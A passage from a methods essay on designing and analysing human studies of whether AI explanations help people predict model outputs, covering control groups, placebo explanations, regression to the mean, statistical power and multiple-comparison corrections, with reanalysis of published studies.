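The same comparison weakens the best result for the income data. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points, but the other four methods raised it by an average of 3.1, a difference of about 8.2 points. These subtractions probably remove too much, since some of the other explanations may have taught people something. Nobody can tell how much too much without a group that went through both rounds and never saw an explanation.

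The round without explanations has to come first for every participant, because people can't unlearn an explanation. This rules out reversing the order for half of the participants, which is how researchers often deal with order effects. For a similar reason, Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not let workers do a second task. A designer can still prepare two equally difficult sets of test items, A and B. Half of the participants get A before the explanations and B afterwards, and the other half get B first. Nobody then answers the same item twice, and any remaining difference in difficulty averages out. Practice at predicting the model and a second look at the examples would still raise the second score.

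### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be closer to average the next time, because they were partly due to luck that is unlikely to repeat. Suppose everyone in a study would correctly predict 65% of a model's outputs in the long run. If a group of four people answer 32 items each, they give 128 answers, and the group's average score has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. With five such groups, the lowest-scoring one will typically start at about 60%. In the second round it will probably score about 65%, so it will appear to gain about five points even if the explanations are useless.

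Regression to the mean biases a conclusion when researchers single out a group that started low, or the group with the largest gain, which often started low. It doesn't bias the average change across all groups, because the lucky groups fall as much as the unlucky ones rise.

Hase and Bansal checked for this. In each dataset and each kind of test, the method with the largest gain started above the overall average, except in one case where it started 1.15 points below. A group that starts above average tends to fall, and a group only 1.15 points below would be expected to regain about a point at most. They also estimated first-round scores with a statistical model that pulls low averages towards the overall average. These checks are convincing evidence that the best methods didn't merely have unlucky first rounds. They don't rule out lucky second rounds, which also help a method come out on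 top, and they don't address improvement from practice.

The problem returns when researchers ask whether explanations help weaker participants more. If x is a participant's first score, μ the average and r the correlation between the two rounds, then with no real change and equal spread in both rounds,

expected second score = μ + r(x − μ).

With μ = 65% and r = 0.5, people who score 55% in the first round will average 60% in the second, and people who score 75% will average 70%. If a researcher split the participants by first score, explanations would appear to help the low scorers by five points and hurt the high scorers by five, even if nobody had read them. To test whether explanations have these effects, the researcher needs to split a comparison group in the same way.

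### Separate groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise Hase and Bansal's study, arguing that always testing people first without explanations and then with them can heavily bias the results. They also object to showing participants the true labels, but this objection is weaker because participants saw the labels in both rounds, so the labels alone can't explain a gain. Someone who can recognise a husky also knows its true label without being shown it.

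In their own experiment, Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and put each of them in a single condition. Participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new pictures, and did this three times with new pictures. They could look back at the current five examples while predicting, which eases the memory problem. Some saw no explanations, some saw one of six kinds of heatmap on the examples, and some saw an uninformative map, which marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model at all. No explanations appeared during the tests. There were about 30 people per condition for each of three sets of pictures:

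| Pictures | Condition | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| | Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| | Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | No explanation | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| | Uninformative map | 72.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| | Grad-CAM | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | No explanation | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
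| | Uninformative map | 60.7% | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| | Grad-CAM | 54.4% | 52.5% | 54.1% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM made this visible, and over the three sessions the people who saw it averaged 20.9 points more than those who saw no explanation. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them, and none of the six methods did significantly better than no explanation. They had balanced the husky pictures in the same way, so balancing alone doesn't account for the difference. They favor the view that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for, so it helps little when the two classes look alike in the highlighted places.

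On the leaves, people without explanations improved by 8.5 points between the first session and the third. They had seen ten more examples by then, and the later test pictures may have been easier. A researcher who tested one group at the start, introduced heatmaps, and tested again two sessions later could have credited the heatmaps with all 8.5 points. The advantage of Grad-CAM over no explanation also shrank from 11.8 points to 3.8 over the sessions. Heatmaps seem to have helped people learn from a few examples, and seeing more examples then gave them much of the same benefit.

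Colin and colleagues report each method's accuracy divided by the baseline accuracy, so Grad-CAM gets 1.34 for the huskies. This ratio is hard to compare between tests because its highest possible value depends on the baseline. *VisionLogic* (2025) repeated the design with 465 people and its own picture sets. People without explanations averaged 85.7% on kit foxes and red foxes, so the highest possible ratio was 1.17. A difference in percentage points, reported next to the baseline, is easier to interpret. The high baseline also shows why a new study needs its own baseline group, as *VisionLogic* had.

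Using separate groups avoids the order problem, because nobody takes the same test twice. This design relies on random assignment to make the groups alike, and excluding participants afterwards can make them differ. Colin and colleagues analysed only the 723 people who passed their screening, and some of the checks took place during the main experiment, after participants had entered their groups. If a confusing heatmap made people more likely to fail a check, the group that saw it would be left with a larger share of able participants, and its score would be too high. Researchers should finish screening before they assign people to groups, or at least report how many they excluded from each group.

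### Adding a group that sees the examples twice

A designer can keep the pre/post design and measure t directly. After the first round, a randomly chosen half of the participants go back over the same examples with explanations, while the other half go back over them for the same length of time, still without explanations. Both halves then take the second test.

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 72% in the group with explanations and from 60% to 67% in the other group. The difference in differences is the first group's change minus the second group's:

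(72 − 60) − (67 − 60) = 12 − 7 = 5 points.

In the earlier notation, this is (t + e) − t = e. A one-group study would have reported 12 points, 7 of which would have come from seeing the examples again and retaking the test.

The subtraction is valid only if t is the same in both groups, and it may not be. People who get the same unexplained examples twice may get bored and try less hard, which would make the explanations look better than they are. People who have to read explanations may be more tired by the second test, which would make the explanations look worse than they are. Starting accuracy also matters, because a group that begins at 90% has little room to improve with practice. Random assignment makes similar starting accuracy likely, and the researcher can check it.

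*CoAX* comes close to this design. Its groups all had the same numbers of training and test trials, and one group never saw an explanation. When everyone took a test without explanations, people who had trained with them did significantly better than those who hadn't, though the exact pattern varied between datasets. This is better evidence of learning than a gain within a single group. But the groups with explanations predicted each training example twice, before and after seeing the explanation, while the group without explanations presumably predicted each one once. A fairer comparison would have asked that group to reconsider each prediction too. The group was also small, since the researchers weighted assignment so that about one person in seven joined it, or roughly 16 people for each of three datasets.

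Some researchers have good reasons for using only one group. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel* describes a training programme in Thailand whose participating organisations would not release extra staff to serve as a comparison group. Researchers testing explanations of a film-review classifier do not have this problem. Withholding a LIME display harms no one, and the only added cost is paying the comparison group's participants.

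The first test may also change how people use the explanations. People who have seen the items know what to look for, so an explanation might help them more than it would help someone who hasn't. The Solomon four-group plan, which *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* uses for a teaching programme, can detect this. Two groups receive the treatment and two do not, and in each pair only one group takes the first test. Comparing the two untreated groups shows the effect of the first test by itself. Comparing the effect of treatment with and without a first test shows whether the test made the treatment more effective. Few studies of explanations could recruit enough people for four groups, but if the explanations are meant for people who will never have taken a test, this possible effect is a reason to use separate groups instead of a first test.

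### Placebo explanations

Having an explanation to read may make people study the examples more carefully, whatever it contains. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. Colin and colleagues included their uninformative map for this reason.

The map didn't make people more accurate. Relative to no explanation, its scores were 0.95 for the huskies, 1.02 for the leaves and 0.94 for the foxes. In *VisionLogic*, a similar map scored 0.92 for huskies, 1.00 for otters and beavers, and 0.93 for foxes. Each shortfall is small for groups of this size, but the pattern is much the same in both studies. Participants may have taken the eye-catching regions to be the model's reasons and learned the wrong rule. If so, the map was more misleading than neutral, and comparing real explanations with it exaggerates their benefit. Grad-CAM's average advantage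 on the huskies is 20.9 points over no explanation but 23.9 over the map.

A verbal placebo can be safer because it can repeat what people already know. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. The placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which anyone would assume of a recommended move. The informative version named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking a king and a rook at once. They argue that comparing an explanation only with no explanation isn't enough, because almost any explanation makes users more satisfied.

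In a second experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension, as worked out by an online calculator. Three groups of 63 practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got nothing more, one got a placebo such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", and one learned the reason, for example that a long life makes it worth waiting for higher monthly payments. All three then took a test of ten new cases without explanations:

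| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

Every group improved, including the one that never saw an explanation. The test errors are a better comparison than the practice errors, which are not a true baseline because explanations had already begun during practice. On the test, the informative group clearly beat the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.073). When Shymanski and colleagues scored the test by the bonus money people earned, the informative group beat both other groups. They also conclude that the placebo was equivalent to no explanation, but they counted any difference in error of less than half a year as equivalent.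 By that standard, the 0.35-year difference between the informative group and the group without explanations would hardly matter either.

An explanation that beats a placebo may still be no better than no explanation, so a study with a placebo group should also have a group that sees no explanation. The placebo group then helps show why accuracy rose. If the placebo and the real explanation raise accuracy equally, people probably benefited from reading more carefully, not from learning anything about the model.

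Placebos matter even more when a study measures confidence. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, explanations made the language-model judges more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks. A placebo test showed that the increase in confidence came from the presence of text, whatever it contained. If people react the same way, a researcher who asks for confidence ratings alongside forced answers could mistake the added confidence for better understanding.

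Placebos made by shuffling, so that each film review carries the LIME list of a different review, give people false information about the model, although they preserve the layout and length. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or misleading explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. A more neutral placebo for the film reviews would be "The model labelled this review positive because its wording fits that label better than the other one", in a display about as long as the real explanation.

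### What each design costs

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that slightly more than 55% of them used separate groups, assigning each person to a single condition, usually with at least about 30 participants.

To compare costs, suppose that scores have the same standard deviation σ in each round and that a person's two scores correlate at r. With N participants in total, divided equally between two groups where there are two, the variance of the estimated effect is

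- 2σ²(1 − r)/N for one group tested before and after explanations
- 4σ²/N for separate groups tested once
- 8σ²(1 − r)/N for two groups tested twice.

For the same precision, a second group that takes both tests therefore requires four times as many people as a one-group design, whatever the value of r. Half of the increase comes from dividing people between groups, and half from the noise in the second group's change. Separate groups tested once need fewer people than this if r is below 0.5 and more if it is above. With r = 0.5, the designs compare as follows:

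| Design | Participants | What can still distort the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One group, before and after | 20 | Practice, fatigue, a second look at the examples |
| Separate groups, tested once | 80 | Chance differences between people, extra effort from having more to read |
| Before and after, with a group that sees the examples again unexplained | 80 | Boredom in the second group, extra effort from having more to read |
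| Before and after, with a placebo group | 80, or 120 with an unexplained group as well | A placebo that misleads people |

The one-group figure is low partly because that design estimates t + e instead of e. Twenty people are enough to estimate t + e quite precisely, but that estimate doesn't separate e from t.

The cost per participant also varies between studies. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for a task of five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one more method on one set of pictures costs about $50. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour for long in-person sessions, so each extra participant adds more to the cost.

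A study that compares several explanations needs fewer extra tests per explanation, because one group that sees no explanations can serve as the control for all of them. Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests in ten conditions, or about four per condition. Adding a control condition of that size for each of the two datasets would have required about eight more tests. Groups of four would have given only a rough estimate of t, but it might have shown whether the explanations contributed to the 6.1-point average rise in the counterfactual test.

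## Estimating the effect and choosing the sample size

After collecting the answers, the researcher must estimate the gain and check whether chance could have produced it. Hase and Bansal's study is a good example because it used all four controls, yet most of its questions remained open.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal randomly assigned their 32 students to the ten pairings of explanation and dataset. They excluded two students who did badly on the screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. A response seems to be one item that a student answered both before and after seeing explanations. A student who finished everything would contribute 64 responses, so the 179 responses for LIME on the income data probably came from three or four people.

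Before explanations, students averaged 62.67% on the reviews and 70.74% on the income data. Both scores are above 50% despite the balancing, as expected if students and models find some of the same items hard. The table gives the change after explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The first two result columns split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by test.

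| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
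| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on the income data (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the true change were zero. The other 18 results are inconclusive, but they don't show that the explanations had no effect. For example, Composite's interval for the reviews runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

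Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did". These ratings did not predict accuracy in the counterfactual test. The interval for the change in the chance of a right answer when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on the reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 on the income data. Composite got the second-highest average rating on the income data, 5.10, but raised accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point. Hase and Bansal note that they haven't shown there is no association. At the upper ends of those intervals, a rating two steps higher would go with about ten percentage points more accuracy, as much as the best explanations in the study added. Still, researchers can't rely on people's ratings to tell whether an explanation helps them predict a model.

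### Why responses are not independent

Many of the 179 LIME responses come from the same student or concern the same record, so they aren't independent evidence. If one student happens to find LIME's weights easy to use, that student's gain shows up in some 60 responses. Likewise, if LIME happens to be useful for one particular record, everyone who sees that record benefits. The simplest way to calculate a margin of error doesn't account for this, because it treats the responses as 179 separate pieces of evidence.

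Suppose that P people each answer the same I items in both rounds. People differ in how much they gain, with variance σ²ₚ, and items differ in how much explanations help with them, with variance σ²ᵢ. The remaining noise in single answers has variance σ²ₑ. Then

variance of the average gain = σ²ₚ/P + σ²ᵢ/I + σ²ₑ/(P × I).

Only the last term shrinks with the total number of responses. Treating responses as independent divides all three variances by P × I, which understates the first two terms.

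Hase and Bansal used a block bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by resampling people and items:

1. Draw as many people as the condition contains, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw items in the same way.
3. Collect the drawn people's answers to the drawn items. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times give six copies of each answer.
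4. Calculate the change in accuracy.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) analyses this way of resampling rows and columns together. No bootstrap estimates the variance exactly for such data. This one overestimates it, and the excess is about twice the variance we would calculate by treating the responses as independent. Owen calls the excess mild as long as the noise in single answers does not dominate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that the estimate is usually still only mildly too large when some answers are missing, as they are when students leave early.

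With right-or-wrong answers, though, the noise often dominates. In an invented study of 30 people and 32 items, people's gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, items' gains have one of 10 points, and σ²ₑ is 0.25. The true standard error of the average gain is 2.6 points. Treating all 960 responses as independent gives 1.7, and resampling people and items gives about 3.5. Owen mentions one remedy, which is to run both bootstraps and subtract twice the smaller variance from the larger. This gives 2.6 here but can by chance produce a negative variance.

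The small number of people in Hase and Bansal's conditions has the opposite effect and tends to make p-values too low. When a condition has three people, one resample in nine is the same person three times, and on average the bootstrap understates the variance between people by a third. For significance at the 5% level, a t-test on the three people's average gains would require the mean to be 4.3 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96. LIME's gain on the income data is 2.5 bootstrap standard errors. The published p-values are therefore rough, and the tables don't show whether they are too high or too low.

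### The estimated baseline

Nobody had seen an explanation in the first round, so differences between the groups' first scores came from who was in them and from luck. Hase and Bansal therefore estimated each group's baseline with a random-effects model, which pulls the group's own average towards the average of all groups. With τ for the standard deviation of the groups' true baselines and s for the standard error of one group's measured baseline,

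estimated baseline = overall average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (group average − overall average).

If τ is 3 points and s is 4, the fraction is 9/25, or 0.36. A group that scored 62% when the overall average was 70% gets an estimated baseline of 67.1%. If it then scores 70% with explanations, its gain is 2.9 points instead of 8. This guards against mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the explanations.

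The adjustment weakens the main advantage of a pre/post design, which is that each person's ability cancels out. If a group of unusually able students scores 78% in both rounds, it has gained nothing, but the adjustment lowers its baseline to 72.9%, so it appears to gain 5.1 points. The groups with the largest gains nearly all started above the overall average, so if Hase and Bansal measured changes from the adjusted baselines, as they seem to have done, the adjustment made most of those gains larger. A study with 30 people in each group would hardly need the adjustment, because random assignment would make the groups similar and each group's own first score would be precise enough.

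Because of the adjustment, the accuracies in Hase and Bansal's slides may also differ from what each group scored. For example, the 81.99% for LIME on the income data is the average baseline of all groups plus LIME's gain.

### One set of items for everyone

All students who worked on a dataset saw the same items, so no group could do better by getting easier ones. This makes comparisons between explanations fairer. But as Hase and Bansal note, each extra test then adds less information, and the intervals are wider.

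Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone answers the same items, adding participants usually raises power only to a ceiling, which can be low. The ceiling exists because the term σ²ᵢ/I in the formula above doesn't depend on the number of participants. With 32 items whose gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error can't fall below 1.8 points, and the chance of detecting a 5-point gain can't exceed 81%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the ceiling is 47%.

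For a similar reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends repeating such a study with new items, and often more of them. A second study with the same 32 reviews could reproduce a result that depends on a quirk of those reviews.

A designer can keep the comparison fair and still cover many items by preparing, say, ten balanced sets of 32 items. In every condition, one participant gets set 1, another gets set 2, and so on. Each condition then covers the same 320 items, while nobody answers more than 32. Someone who only wants to know about a fixed list of cases, such as the standard scenarios in a training course, doesn't need to treat the items as a sample.

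### How large a gain the study could detect

A margin of ±9.5 points is about typical for Hase and Bansal's results. The standard error is then 9.5/1.96, or about 4.85 points. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the two-sided 5% level, the true gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is 13.6 points. No explanation in the study raised accuracy by that much.

If an explanation really raised accuracy by 5 points, this study would detect it only about 18% of the time. The required amount of data grows with the square of the precision, so detecting 5 points rather than 13.6 would take about (13.6/5)² ≈ 7.4 times as much data. That is equivalent to running the whole study about seven times, with new students and new items each time, for a total of nearly 290 tests. Recruiting seven times as many students to answer the same items would not be enough, because of the ceiling.

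Low power also distorts significant results, which tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its sign (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). With a standard error of 4.85, a true gain of 5 points reaches significance only if the estimate is 9.5 or more, and those significant estimates average 12. LIME's 11.25 points on the income data could easily be a chance overestimate of an effect half that size.

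Small studies of this kind are common. Card and colleagues reviewed 41 papers, all from a 2019 language-processing conference, in which people rated the output of systems. The most common design had three people rate each of about 100 items. They estimated that a study with this design would usually miss differences that weren't large.

As a starting point, Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that comparing two conditions within the same people takes just over 50 participants for 80% power if the effect is 0.4 standard deviations. Separate groups or interactions require 100, 200 or more. A 5-point gain in simulation accuracy is an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. If someone is right 65% of the time, their score on 32 items has a standard deviation of 8.4 points from luck alone. The difference between two such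 scores has a standard deviation of about 12 points, and 5/12 is roughly 0.4.

That figure ignores differences between items. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the study instead:

1. Choose the smallest gain that would matter, such as 5 points.
2. Give each imaginary participant a baseline ability and a personal gain, and each imaginary item a difficulty and a gain of its own. A pilot study can suggest how much these should vary.
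3. Generate right and wrong answers for both rounds.
4. Run the planned statistical test on them.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

A simulation that treats all participants as identical will overstate the study's power. It's also best to repeat the simulation for a range of gains and variances, since nobody knows the true ones in advance. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power after a study from the observed gain. The figure of 13.6 points doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the width of the intervals.

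### Ten comparisons in each table

Hase and Bansal published two tables, one by dataset and one by test, with ten comparisons in each. If none of the explanations had an effect and the ten comparisons in a table were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < .05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance that the smallest of the ten p-values would be .014 or lower is 13%, and for .032 it is 28%.

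The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result needs a p-value of .005 or less to be significant. The results for LIME on the income data and Prototype in the counterfactual test don't meet that threshold. They also aren't significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is more lenient because it limits the share of false alarms among the significant results.

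This weakens the study's positive findings a good deal. Hase and Bansal call LIME's result on the income data the only "definitive improvement" across both tests. After correction, that result and Prototype's are promising leads for a new study. If Hase and Bansal had named LIME on the income data as their main comparison before collecting data, they could have reported p = .014 without correction.

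But the correction isn't evidence that explanations don't help. It makes the test stricter and leaves the intervals at least as wide as before, so most of these methods could still help by five or ten points. The data are compatible with Hase and Bansal's remark that many explanation methods "may not noticeably help users", but also with the opposite. Their point about method still holds, since the controls worked as intended and showed how little a study of this size can establish.

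A study loses less power if it tests fewer questions. Averaged over the ten conditions in the table by dataset, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points if the conditions were independent. The real margin is wider because the conditions share items, and the average includes any effect of practice. Still, a single planned test of whether the explanations help at all would give a far more precise answer than ten separate tests.

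Larger groups also make it easier to detect an effect after correcting for multiple comparisons. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per condition and used Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing every pair of conditions. On the husky pictures, participants still did better with three of the six heatmap methods than with no explanation, with p-values from below .001 to .034.

### What one participant's score can show

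On 32 balanced items, a blind guesser averages 16 right. The probability of getting 22 or more right by luck is 2.505%, so the two-sided p-value for 22 is .0501, just above the 5% level, while for 23 it is .020. A participant therefore needs 23 right answers, or 72%, to score significantly above chance.

Participants can beat chance without explanations, however. The average student on the income data was already getting the equivalent of 22.6 out of 32 before seeing any. To test whether one participant improved, the researcher should compare the two rounds item by item, as in McNemar's test, and count only the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose a participant rises from 20 right out of 32 to 26, a gain of 19 percentage points, with eight items newly right and two newly wrong. If explanations made no difference, each of the ten changes would be equally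 likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time. A gain this large can therefore be luck in one person, which is why studies compare averages.

### Five ways to state a gain

Suppose method A raises simulation accuracy from 55% to 70% in one study, and method B raises it from 80% to 90% in another. Which explanation did more depends on the measure:

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Larger |
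|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 15 points | 10 points | A |
| Ratio to baseline | 1.27 | 1.13 | A |
| Rise in chance-corrected accuracy | 30 points | 20 points | A |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 33% | 50% | B |
| Rise in d′, with no response bias | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |

The difference is the easiest measure to understand, and its margin of error is the easiest to calculate. The ratio, which Colin and colleagues use, favours methods that start from a low baseline. Chance-corrected accuracy is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. With two balanced options, this correction doubles every difference. It becomes useful when tests offer different numbers of options.

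The share of remaining errors removed is the measure that Mayne and colleagues call normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

They introduced normalised gain because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has since adopted it. In their own results, it reversed the ranking of two language models. Explanations by GPT-5 nano raised other models' accuracy at predicting it by 10.02 points, compared with 9.55 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had the higher baseline, so its normalised gain was larger, at 34.72% against 32.81%. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so neither ranking is secure.

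Mayne and colleagues warn that the normalised gain becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. It also weights gains and losses unequally. If one participant rises from 70% to 80% and another falls from 80% to 70%, their average accuracy stays at 75%, but their normalised gains are +33% and −50%, which average −8%. Researchers should therefore calculate the normalised gain from group average accuracies instead of averaging each participant's gain.

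A normalised gain of 100% is not always achievable either, since some language models change their answers from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who always knew a model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen3-32B and 34.9% for gemma-3-27B-it, but these are 46% and 38% of what was achievable.

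The last measure, d′, separates how well participants can tell the two outputs apart from their preference for one answer. If the hit rate is the share of "positive" outputs that a participant predicts correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of "negative" outputs that the participant wrongly predicts to be "positive", then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A participant with hit and false-alarm rates of 97.7% and 50% has a d′ of 2 and, on balanced items, an accuracy of 74%. Suppose this participant then stops favouring "positive", and the rates become 84.1% and 15.9%. Accuracy rises to 84%, but d′ is still 2. An explanation that merely corrected the participant's idea of how often the model outputs "positive" would show a ten-point gain in accuracy and none in d′. Telling participants about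 the balance beforehand should remove much of this bias, and d′ can check whether it did.

With only 16 items of each kind, a participant may well get all of one kind right, which makes d′ infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so that 16 out of 16 becomes 16.5 out of 17. If participants give probabilities, the researcher can instead calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "positive" item received a higher probability of "positive" than a randomly chosen "negative" one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUROC and accuracy for AI agents that predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour.

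If explanations appear beside the items to be predicted, some may give away the answer, and an average can hide this label leakage. Hase and colleagues calculate the gain separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight. If 90% of explanations leak the answer and add 30 points, while the rest add 2, the ordinary average is about 27 points and the equally weighted average is 16.

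If two methods share the same baseline, the first four measures always rank them in the same order, and d′ does too when there is no response bias. Randomly assigning participants to groups that take the same test therefore removes most of the disagreement between measures. The best main result is then the difference in points, reported next to the baseline, with d′ or the accuracy for each class as a check.

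### What to preregister

To preregister a study is to file a dated plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned comparisons from ones the researcher picked after seeing the results. Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan and calculating power before any human evaluation, and *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of such experiments, asks for the result of the power calculation and the script behind it. For a simulation test, the plan should fix:

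- the main comparison and the measure of gain, for example the difference in points between LIME and no explanation on the income data
- the smallest gain worth detecting, and the simulation that led to the sample size
- how many items each participant gets, how the program selects and balances them, and whether participants share them
- the rules for excluding participants, with screening before assignment to groups
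- the statistical test, including how it allows for differences between people and between items
- the other comparisons, and the correction for making several of them
- when data collection stops

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. If there is no effect, a researcher who tests for significance after each of five equal batches of participants, and stops as soon as p falls below .05, will still find one about 14% of the time.

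## Checking published studies against the controls

Six questions are enough to judge most published simulation studies:

1. What would the best guessing strategy have scored on the test items? The candidates are always giving one class, always naming the true label and, if participants saw an earlier output, always answering "same as before".
2. If the test used edited inputs, what share of the edits left the model's output unchanged?
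3. Did participants have to answer every item? If not, does the paper give coverage as well as precision?
4. What did people score without explanations, on the same items and with the same question?
5. Did participants see explanations of the very items they had to predict?
6. How wide is the interval around the gain, and does it allow for answers that share a participant or an item?

Papers often leave out the confidence interval, but a reader can estimate it. With n answers in each of two conditions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is at most about 140/√n percentage points, which is 14 points for 100 answers and 4.4 for 1,000. This formula assumes that all answers are independent, so the true margin may be wider or, in a pre/post design, narrower.

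### Hong and Roth's follow-up questions

Hong and Roth's human study had 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The researchers chose 50 yes/no questions and paired each with seven follow-up questions, one of each kind. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They had to choose "yes" or "no" every time. Hong and Roth told anyone who had no idea to guess, pick the lowest confidence level, and write that it was a guess.

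Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The next table gives accuracy for each kind of follow-up question, next to what "same as before" would score on Hong and Roth's full set of questions:

| Follow-up question | "Same as before", full set | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 65.1% | 76% | 82% |
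| Moves along a scale | 60.3% | 82% | 84% |
| Replaces the key term | 59.9% | 76% | 80% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption | 46.6% | 36% | 40% |

The figures in the first two columns have a correlation of about 0.91 across the seven kinds. We would expect this if many participants repeated the model's first answer, as they said they did. Hong and Roth's guidelines had encouraged this by listing "same conditions → same answer", with a sample justification, among the patterns participants might use in the first phase.

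Repeating the first answer would score only 60% to 65% on the full set, but participants scored 76% to 82% on the three kinds with the smallest changes. Either they knew something more, or GPT-4 changed its answer less often on the 50 chosen questions than on the rest. The 36% score for reversed assumptions is just as ambiguous. The guidelines also suggested "opposite conditions → opposite answer", and participants who followed that advice would do badly if GPT-4 mostly kept its answer. Readers can't tell which explanations are right, because Hong and Roth report the share of changed answers only for the full set.

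To estimate the sampling error, we need the number of answers. Hong and Roth write that they evaluated 100 questions of each kind. If they mean 100 in each phase, there were 700 answers per phase. With the phases treated as independent, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.614 × 0.386/700 + 0.634 × 0.366/700) = 2.6 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points.

The published percentages suggest that there were only half as many answers. Thirteen of the 14 are even numbers, as they would have to be with 50 answers each. The exception, 47%, looks like a misprint for 46%, because the overall figure of 63.4% is correct only with 46%. If so, there were 350 answers per phase, and 222 were right with explanations, compared with 215 without. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, and the interval runs from −5 to +9.

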